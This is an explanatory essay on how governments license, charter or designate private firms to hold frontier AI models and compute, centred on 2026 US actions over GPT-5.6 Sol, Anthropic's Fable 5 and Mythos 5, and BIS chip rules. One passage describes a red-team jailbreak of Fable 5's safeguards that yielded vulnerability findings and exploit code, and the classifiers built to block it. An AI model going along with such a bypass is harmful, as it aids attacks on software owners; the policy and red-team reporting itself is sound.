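# Licensing, chartering and designating private firms to hold powerful AI models and compute

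## What it means to make a private firm a trusted holder

Governments can leave a powerful AI model with its developer, take it into public ownership, or name private firms, called trusted holders, that may hold it on conditions. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 organisations, and The Next Web (2026) reported that the US government had approved each one. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting the release at the government's request and had told the government which "trusted partners" were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was more direct in a staff memo, saying that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to press reports cited in Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). The public got the model on 9 July, after the administration approved a broad release, according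 to Quartz (2026).

### Licence, charter, designation, custody

None of the 20 organisations held a licence. A licence is permission to do something otherwise forbidden, and it is open to any firm that meets the stated conditions. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched how one might work for AI. A company planning a very large training run (the computation that produces a model) would first submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe. A regulator would approve or refuse it, with no limit on the number of companies approved. Companies outside the scheme could not amass the chips for such a run.

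A charter is more exclusive than a license. It is a legal instrument that creates a company or grants it special powers for a stated purpose, often for a fixed term and often to the exclusion of everyone else. When the English Crown chartered the East India Company in 1600, it gave the company a monopoly on English trade with Asia for fifteen years. Other merchants, however competent, could not gain the same right by meeting a standard.

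Designation is the general word, and it covers licences, charters and plain lists of approved names. It means an official act that names a particular firm as trusted to hold or receive something that others may not. The list of Sol's first users was a designation with no licence behind it. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump directed agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers and officials select trusted partners together. In the same section he disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing. (Confusingly, the order uses the verb "designate" for models. A "covered frontier model" is one that agencies judge, by a classified test of cyber capability, to fall under the order.)

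Custody is a duty to keep something safe for others without the right to use it for oneself, as when a bank holds a client's share certificates. A licence, by contrast, gives permission. Sol's early partners were nearly the opposite of custodians, since they could use the model but never possessed it. OpenAI is not a custodian in the strict sense either, because it built the model to sell its use. A hosting company is closer to one. OpenAI announced that Sol would also run from July on the platform of Cerebras, a chip maker. A host in that position has the model on its machines but presumably has no right to use it for its own purposes.

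### Weights, chips and access

A firm might hold the model itself, the machines that run it, or only the ability to send it requests. The firm can lose control of each in a different way.

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. Copying leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing to alert the owner. Belfield cites a scale of five security levels from RAND, a research organisation, and reports that in September 2024 no AI company had reached the third. By that measure, none could "likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats", and they would have been even less able to stop a hostile state. That assessment is more than two years old, and companies may well have improved since. Belfield also expected that firms wanting protection against states would need help from their own government's intelligence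 agencies, so the government would be helping to guard what it had entrusted to private firms.

Compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run models, is bulky and countable. Counting chips can reveal that some have been smuggled to a buyer the government would have refused, but not that a data centre's owner is renting computing time to such a customer, because the chips never move. Belfield therefore wants reports on large cloud jobs for foreign customers and on how data centres are using their chips, as well as inspections of the hardware.

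Access to a running model is the most limited of these holdings. The customer sends requests and receives answers while the weights stay on the developer's or the host's machines. A customer can still pass access on by sharing an account or by building a product that forwards requests from people the developer would have turned away. The developer still sees the traffic. OpenAI describes automatic classifiers that examine Sol's output as it is produced and, in higher-risk cases, can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. Staff or systems can then look for a pattern across the whole account. A reseller who mixes many people's requests in one account presumably makes that pattern harder to detect.

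The losses also differ in whether anyone can undo them. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disabled its two most advanced models for all users after the US government issued an export control order on 12 June 2026. A firm can end access to a model in an afternoon. It can also stop renting out chips, and an inspector may find smuggled ones. But once someone has copied a model's weights, nobody can be confident of getting them back.

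### The case for private holders

The most obvious reason to rely on private firms is that they already have the models, the engineers and the money. Belfield estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took ten thousand times as much computation as GPT-2, and that another jump of that size was possible by 2030. Such a run would need tens of millions of top-end chips, about 5 gigawatts of power and a cumulative investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A state could find the money, but it would have to compete for the same chips and the same few thousand specialists, and it would first have to learn what the firms already know.

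It also helps that there are few possible holders. According to Belfield, a government that watches the five to ten largest companies is watching nearly everyone who could train a leading model. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the sensitive goods covered by nuclear export controls. He acknowledges that if training methods become cheaper, or developers learn to spread a training run over many scattered sites, the number of possible holders will rise and much of the argument will no longer hold.

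*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use AI systems internally, proposes that firms open their internal systems to official evaluation and oversight in return for privileged access to resources the state controls. This exchange lets the government see much more of a firm's internal systems than prohibitions alone would.

### State ownership

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several forms that a national project could take, including nationalising existing developers, building a separate state project, and forming a public-private partnership. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, makes a moral case for nationalisation, arguing that AI is like a weapon of mass destruction and should not be left in the hands of oligarchs. A public owner has no shareholders pressing for an early release and answers, at least in principle, to voters.

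*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines the practical case for and against merging the Western projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can match people across most intellectual work. Forethought found that a merger would probably reduce racing between Western companies, and with it the temptation to skimp on safety. A single project could draw on the government's best security, but it would also be a more tempting target, and China might respond by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the model weights. Forethought tentatively concluded that centralising would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. Rival projects have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's malpractice, and they compete to sell good tools to everybody else.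 A single project could be designed with checks and balances, but these would be a matter of policy, and whoever ran the project could drop them later.

This argument is about the number of projects and only indirectly about who owns them. A state could own one laboratory among several, or it could give a single private company an exclusive charter. An exclusive charter would bring most of the concentration Forethought fears without any of the public control Ackerman wants. So the objection to nationalisation supports private holding only where there are several holders who can check each other, which conflicts with the wish to have few of them.

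Public shareholding is a milder proposal. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the federal government take a 50% stake in the major AI companies, a portfolio worth about $7 trillion, according to Cameron (2026), who argues against the idea in *Silicon Valley Socialism*. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend government stakes in large companies for their "civic dividends". Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rejects both political control and ownership, and says such calls accompany every technological revolution. Shares give the public a claim on profits and perhaps some votes, but they do not settle who guards the model weights or who may use them.

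### Open availability

The other alternative is to release the model to everyone. OpenAI argued for this while complying with the government's request, writing that a gated release "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". The strongest part of this argument concerns cyber defenders. OpenAI judged Sol better at finding and repairing software flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. If that is right, every week of restriction leaves hospitals and utilities with flaws they could have fixed. OpenAI had a commercial interest in reaching this conclusion, though the reasoning does not depend on who offers it. Forethought also worries that, in the longer run, keeping very capable systems to a few would leave the rest of the world with much less power to shape its own affairs.

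A developer can sell access to anyone and still keep the weights, monitor use and shut the model off. Once the weights are published, there is no longer a specific holder to designate, so open-weight models are a persistent objection to any licensing scheme.

How widely a model should be released depends largely on whether its capabilities favour attack or defence. There is a good case for wide release when the model finds software flaws that owners can patch. The case for restricting it to a few holders is much stronger when it would help someone make a weapon that has no quick defence, because the attacker needs to succeed only once.

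### The principal-agent problem

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who knows more and wants different things. The problem is serious only when both conditions hold, because officials can correct a firm that keeps no secrets from them and have little need to correct one that shares the state's aims. A government that entrusts AI to a private company has to expect both conditions.

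Until recently, Belfield notes, governments learned of new leading models when companies announced them or chose to give notice. Even developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so regulators have used the amount of computation, which they can know in advance, as a rough proxy for danger. Outsiders have even more difficulty seeing systems that a company uses internally and never sells.

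A firm's financial commitments can affect its aims. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that Anthropic's spending commitments weigh against any pause, even one that its own safety researchers might recommend. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it on terms it cannot cancel, so it would owe more than $400 billion whether or not it slowed down. The piece is advocacy and its figures are second-hand, but the incentive would be much the same if the commitments were half as large.

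The state can be less cautious than the firm it relies on. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, the Pentagon classified Anthropic as a supply chain risk after the company refused it access for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. It is not obvious that perfect obedience from the company would have been safer. The problem of relying on an agent also recurs at lower levels, since the government relies on OpenAI, OpenAI relies on its early partners, and each partner relies on its own staff.

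One approach is to rely on trust as little as possible. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 proposal by three civil society groups called "Zero Trust AI Governance", a phrase from computer security, where it means verifying every user all the time. Companies would have to demonstrate compliance at each stage of development and give outside auditors full access to data. A government could name private holders on those terms, relying on its inspections and giving little weight to the firm's reputation.

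### Five questions

Narayanan and colleagues analyze governance proposals by asking why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. Five narrower questions are enough to analyze proposals for naming private holders.

The June 2026 order gives the government no criteria for selecting trusted partners (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, 2026).

In the same order, the clause on trusted partners gives them early access to models but mentions no duties in return. The order does set confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements for the government's own early access.

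To check that a firm is keeping its models and compute safe, the state can send an inspector or the firm can hire an auditor. Six companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Trusted status is harder to revoke when the holder has a model's weights, because a government that removes the holder from its list still has to make sure that no copy remains. When the holder only has access to the model, the firm providing that access can shut it off.

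Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that officials could use the selection of partners against companies in conflict with the administration, in a comment repeated in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order includes the usual clause that it creates no right enforceable at law against the United States, so a firm that officials leave off the list would need grounds to sue from outside the order.

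## Government approval of frontier models and their early users in 2026

Before OpenAI listed early users for GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic had privately chosen the early users of Claude Mythos, then its most advanced model. On 7 April 2026 it released a preview only to a group of large technology and cybersecurity companies. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. By mid-July officials were reportedly approving the names on Anthropic's list, although Congress had passed no licensing law.

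### Project Glasswing and OpenAI's vetted users

Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners for its programme, Project Glasswing: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure. An organisation's place in the software that everyone else uses mattered because when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, the repair reaches a huge number of computers. A few dozen well-placed organisations can therefore do more with a head start than thousands of ordinary customers could.

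The partners were to use the model for defensive work, scanning their own code and open-source code for weaknesses. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry. The credits suggest that partners had metered access to a running model and never held its weights. Among the partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and Google and Microsoft also develop their own.

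Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reports that the programme's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. This is the company's own count, and it does not show how many flaws were repaired. Anthropic then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements. It had first worked for several weeks with existing partners, open-source maintainers and the US government, so officials already had some part in the programme.

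OpenAI also had programmes for vetted cyber users, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak. Both companies had difficulty judging requests to find weak points in code, because such a request looks the same whether it comes from the person who maintains the code or from someone who wants to break into it. A developer that cannot judge the request can either refuse everyone or check who is asking. Vetting users lets it relax safeguards for people it trusts and keep them for the public.

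### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the day Anthropic announced the expansion. Under the order, vetting before release is voluntary and the government has up to 30 days with each model. According to Tom's Hardware, an early, unsigned draft would have made vetting compulsory, and in May Trump declined to sign a draft that allowed 90 days.

Section 3 of the White House text covers frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. Trump gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations. The agencies included the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They also had to settle the threshold above which a model becomes a covered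 frontier model. The Director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. It isn't entirely clear whether he also rules on each model, because the words "such a determination" directly follow the mention of the threshold. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how close its model came to the threshold.

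A developer that opts in can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The word "other" implies that the government counts itself as a trusted partner. Trump's order sets no limit on the time between the partners' access and the public's, so a company could follow it exactly and still wait much longer than a month for a general release. The order also has no rule for resolving disagreements between the company and officials about a partner.

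The order's trusted partners are supposed to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. In a separate clause, Trump told agencies to help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organisations have the most to gain from a tool that finds their flaws, but unlike Apple and JPMorganChase, they probably have few staff who could use it safely or repair what it finds. Selecting partners with capable security teams would leave many of them out, and the order gives no guidance on how to weigh an organisation's need for the tool against its ability to use it safely.

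Section 3 gives no official the power to refuse a release, and Trump's disclaimer of mandatory licensing also covers preclearance and permits. The disclaimer applies only to section 3, however, and while it withholds a new power, it doesn't limit the powers agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those existing powers ten days later.

An early worry was that the scheme would be too weak. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explainer for members of Congress, warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also pointed out that gathering sensitive details of models in federal systems would make those systems a target. Testing before release was not new, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already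 given the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) access to major models before launch under earlier agreements. The larger changes were the NSA's role in setting the threshold and the government's part in choosing private users.

The government is also a customer of frontier models. The Congressional Research Service reports that on 5 June Trump signed a national security memorandum directing agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The same administration would test models for danger, help decide who else could have them and seek them for its own use.

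### The export-control directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it. In the preceding weeks, Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the deployment, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

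Researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. *Investor and Informant*, a commentary on the episode, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials about it on the evening of 11 June, and that at least five other companies contacted the administration. An administration official gave Axios a similar but vaguer account, saying the government acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos (CNA, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models, Axios reports*).

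At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told the company to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it failed to comply. This covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to a law-firm commentary on Mondaq, he gave the company 90 minutes to comply. The restriction did not apply to American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

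The government used an "is informed" letter, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. Export controls normally work through published lists of goods and destinations. BIS had sent such letters to Nvidia about chip sales to China. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasted this method with public rulemaking, in which affected parties can comment before a rule takes effect. He argued that individual enforcement decisions can add up to a framework before anyone has deliberately designed one.

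Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the 2018 power before. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), by a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, also describes the controls as "unprecedented".

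The law firm Mayer Brown set out the legal difficulties in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The statute defines controlled "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. An earlier rule, which the administration had decided not to enforce, applied to model weights and left open whether a model was technology. BIS said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the technology or source code behind it. Members of Congress had introduced a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests they thought the existing law did not cover it. The military-intelligence rule also names particular countries, while Lutnick's restriction applied to all foreigners everywhere.

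These objections are serious, and no court seems to have ruled on them. Anthropic did not challenge the directive in court, but Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to have it set aside. Because the government soon withdrew the controls, a judge may now find the case moot. If so, Commerce would keep a power whose limits have not been tested in court.

### Why the government acted

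Reuters and Bloomberg both saw the letter but described its reasoning differently. Reuters reported that Lutnick acted because officials feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could get the models. Bloomberg reported in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, published by The Straits Times, that he gave no basis for the restrictions beyond citing the laws. The accounts can both be true if Lutnick stated the risk that the regulation requires him to find but gave no facts to support it. Anthropic's complaint that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern is consistent with this reading.

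In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. It described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic called this jailbreak narrow, unlike a universal one that would unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities, and warned that recalling models on such evidence would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

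Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave more detail. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, less capable models such as GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could also write the exploit demonstration.

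If those tests are sound, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere, and withdrawing Fable did very little for security. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result. It also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed that its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Their judgment is better evidence, though it comes through Anthropic. Officials might also have reasonably worried that whoever found one gap would find others, and testing the known gap cannot rule that out.

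There may have been another reason. Hoefer mentions a report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it. This fear would fit the legal ground Lutnick cited much better than Amazon's finding does, but the evidence for it is weak because the report relies on one anonymous source.

### How the models came back

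Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June he exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable remained unavailable to everyone. On 30 June the government removed the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day.

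The version with fewer safeguards returned first because officials were satisfied with the people who would use it. The exemption also changed the meaning of "trusted partner", from an organisation that a developer and the government agreed to give early access, as in Trump's order, to one legally exempt from a restriction that still bound others, as in Lutnick's letter of 26 June.

To get Fable back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, staff to work beside official testers and significant computing power for government research.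 Fortune (2026) interpreted these promises as an attempt to address security concerns in advance and avoid further delays. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The dispute showed that companies and officials had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed scoring each one on four criteria: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone else could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion, whatever it scored on the others. A shared scale would have given the two sides something specific to disagree about in June. It would not settle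 the score at which the government should step in, and Anthropic was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which have an interest in setting that threshold high.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's say over partner lists

OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6 on the day Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return. In a public post, Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release, so the restriction lasted about two weeks.

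OpenAI agreed to the delay at the government's request. No export-control letter to the company has been reported, and officials cited no law that required the delay. But two weeks earlier the government had effectively taken a competitor's best models off the market in one evening, and OpenAI's management had strong reason to take that into account. OpenAI called the preview a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

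On 17 July CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported a more general arrangement in which the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak needed government approval. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the report and named the government programme as Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was voluntary. PCWPlus' *A Fehér Ház döntheti el, ki használhatja a legerősebb AI-modelleket*, a Hungarian account of the same report, more cautiously described approval as something companies might need in future. Anthropic had acknowledged on 30 June that it was coordinating with the government over which further partners, American and foreign, would get Mythos 5. Officials therefore probably had a real say in the lists by July, but its formal extent is uncertain.

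### The framework nobody could read

The order's deadline for the voluntary framework was 1 August. On 3 August, CBS News reported that the work was complete (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director discussed the agency's central role in the testing programme without naming the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

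The White House previewed the framework to a selected group of technology firms and generally excluded smaller and open-source developers, according to a Semafor report cited by Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Large developers could therefore plan launches around government expectations that small ones had to guess. More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to ask for the framework's publication. The advocacy group Protect Democracy made a request under freedom-of-information law and then sued, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government answered with 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found very little in them.

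Would-be partners had the same trouble as would-be developers. In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership of the trusted-partner programme "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", yet companies could not find out how to join. This matters because a security company can lose customers to competitors that have early use of the strongest model. If it doesn't know the criteria, it cannot improve its security to meet them and can only lobby for membership.

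The administration apparently had still not published the framework or the list by early December. Conner (2026) wrote in mid-October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it or whether it barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Three days later NIST, the NSA and CISA published a separate document, described in the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, with ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that escape their controls. It does not deal with approving models or partners. When officials met the signatories of September's White House Accord on 3 December, the milestones they announced concerned the companies' internal controls and audits, according to CNA.

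The government testing centre that had examined Fable's safeguards, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Former officials said the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Critics worried that politics would influence the centre's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might increase its budget of $10 million a year.

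There is a decent reason to classify the benchmark. Publishing it might reveal which kinds of attack worry officials most, and developers could train models to score just under the threshold. The case for keeping the procedure around the test secret is much weaker, because a government can announce how to apply for partner status, what security an applicant needs and how long a decision takes without telling an attacker anything useful. The names of some partners may deserve protection, since attackers could use a list of organisations with access to Mythos to choose targets. Anthropic nevertheless published the names of its launch partners in April.

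### Licensing in fact, or voluntary cooperation

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner, who wrote the October piece, made the fullest case that all this amounts to licensing. He argues that the president now determines the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and that the directive against Anthropic acts as a threat to every other developer. He accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects to doing this in secret and without a statute. He suggests that officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. He offers no evidence that they have done anything like this, but outsiders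 would struggle to find out because the list is unpublished.

The administration says companies take part by choice, and the text of the order and some of what happened support this. OpenAI got its clearance in less than a fortnight, probably faster than a new licensing agency would have managed. Developers also considered the risk real, and Anthropic had restricted Mythos in April without waiting to be asked. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

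From 12 to 30 June, Anthropic literally needed a licence to give its models to foreigners, but not to American users. OpenAI was never under any known prohibition, so for GPT-5.6 "licensing" describes the practical effect of a request that the company thought it unwise to refuse. That effect was still substantial, and officials spoke of approving models, which suggests that they saw their role as more than advisory.

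Conner's claim that the administration is punishing companies for not complying with its requests is less well supported, because Anthropic had complied. It gave officials early access to Fable, tested the safeguards with them and, if the person who spoke to Reuters is right, obtained their approval. Lutnick restricted the model anyway. (The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic over a separate dispute, so a grudge is possible.) The lesson for other developers is arguably worse than the one Conner draws, because cooperating in advance did not protect the company once officials changed their minds.

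The arrangement most clearly lacks the stated conditions of a licence. An applicant for an ordinary licence can read the standard, prepare to meet it and complain if the regulator departs from it. Anthropic had to negotiate its way back without a published standard, and the companies hoping to become trusted partners had none to work towards. In that respect the government had more discretion in 2026 than a licensing law would normally allow. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the September Accord as a turn towards industry self-policing, but the Accord did not make the framework public or set rules for choosing partners.

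No developer is known to have turned down a request for a limited preview and released its model on the planned date. If one did and the government took no action, the claim that compliance is voluntary would be much more believable, but the companies with models powerful enough to test this have strong reasons not to. Urgency is a fair defence of what officials did in June, when they faced a new kind of model and had not yet written a framework, but it does little to justify keeping the rules secret in December, four months after they finished writing them.

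## Choosing which companies may hold large amounts of compute

Companies that wanted early access to AI models in 2026 had no published criteria to work towards. Criteria did exist for AI chips. BIS, the export-control office behind the June letter to Anthropic, published detailed tests for approving foreign data centres in 2024 and expanded them in 2025. It scrapped the tests in November 2026 and now relies much more on where a company has its headquarters.

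BIS can choose holders because a company in a country under chip controls cannot lawfully receive the chips without a licence or an exemption. Its authority also covers chips that foreign factories make with US technology, so it has a say in who may buy Nvidia's best chips even though they are made in Taiwan.

### Total processing performance

BIS needs a measure of computing power that works for chips of every make and age. It uses total processing performance (TPP):

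TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. These operations make up most of the work in running an AI model. The formula has a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the chip's data sheet. Bit length is the number of bits used to store each number. Including it keeps a chip from seeming twice as powerful merely because it handles numbers half as long. If a chip works at several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest result.

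Nvidia gives the H100, its leading AI chip of 2023, a speed of about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. At 16 bits the chip runs at half the speed and the answer is the same. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which relies on skipping zeros in the data. BIS doesn't count that.)

The November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance). About 760 chips with a TPP of 15,800 each would reach it, which matches the figure of about 750 that TechCrunch reported, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Blackwell chips in Nvidia's newer GB200 servers have a TPP of roughly 40,000 each, so about 300 would reach it. As chips get faster, fewer of them will be needed to reach a fixed threshold.

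The strictest controls apply to any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, which is less than a third of an H100's. They also apply to a chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 if its performance per square millimetre is high enough, since a buyer could otherwise get the same computing power by combining many small chips.

### The data-centre programme of 2024

In October 2024 BIS offered foreign data centres a way to avoid a separate licence for each shipment. It already had a validated end user (VEU) programme for companies in China and India, under which the Commerce Department approves named foreign recipients in advance. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) added a version for data centres in other countries that needed licences for advanced chips, but excluded countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

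An operator had to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it, and disclose any dealings with companies on US sanctions and export blacklists. It also had to describe its physical security, staff access rules, network and suppliers, and explain how much computing power each intended use required. Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then assessed the application. They considered whether the operator's government had given assurances about safe use, so they could reject a company because its government had given none.

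BIS sent each successful applicant a letter listing the goods it could receive and the conditions it had to meet. BIS adjusted these conditions to the risk. They might bar anyone working for a blacklisted company from the site, or limit the computing power that customers from certain countries could use. The operator had to accept on-site reviews by US officials. Twice a year it had to report its stock of chips, when each delivery arrived and who received it, how it was using the computing power, and who its customers were.

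The stock list was a simple form of material accounting, a count of the chips each operator held. The customer list was at least as important, because a count of chips cannot show who is renting them. Inspectors would have found it much harder to check how customers used the chips than to count them, and would have relied largely on the operator's own records of that use. But BIS published both the criteria and the names of approved companies, so a rejected applicant could at least see what it had to improve.

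### Universal and national validated end users

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended this approach to the whole world. BIS required a licence for advanced chips going to any country, with exceptions. Companies from 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could generally buy without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain rules. Arms-embargoed countries remained under the existing near-ban. Every other country got a quota for 2025 to 2027, and BIS would normally approve licences until the quota was used up and refuse them afterwards.

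BIS split the data-centre programme into two classes. Companies could apply for Universal status if they and any ultimate parent were headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies. A single approval let them build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have placed up to 250,000 outside the allied group, spread over at least four countries.

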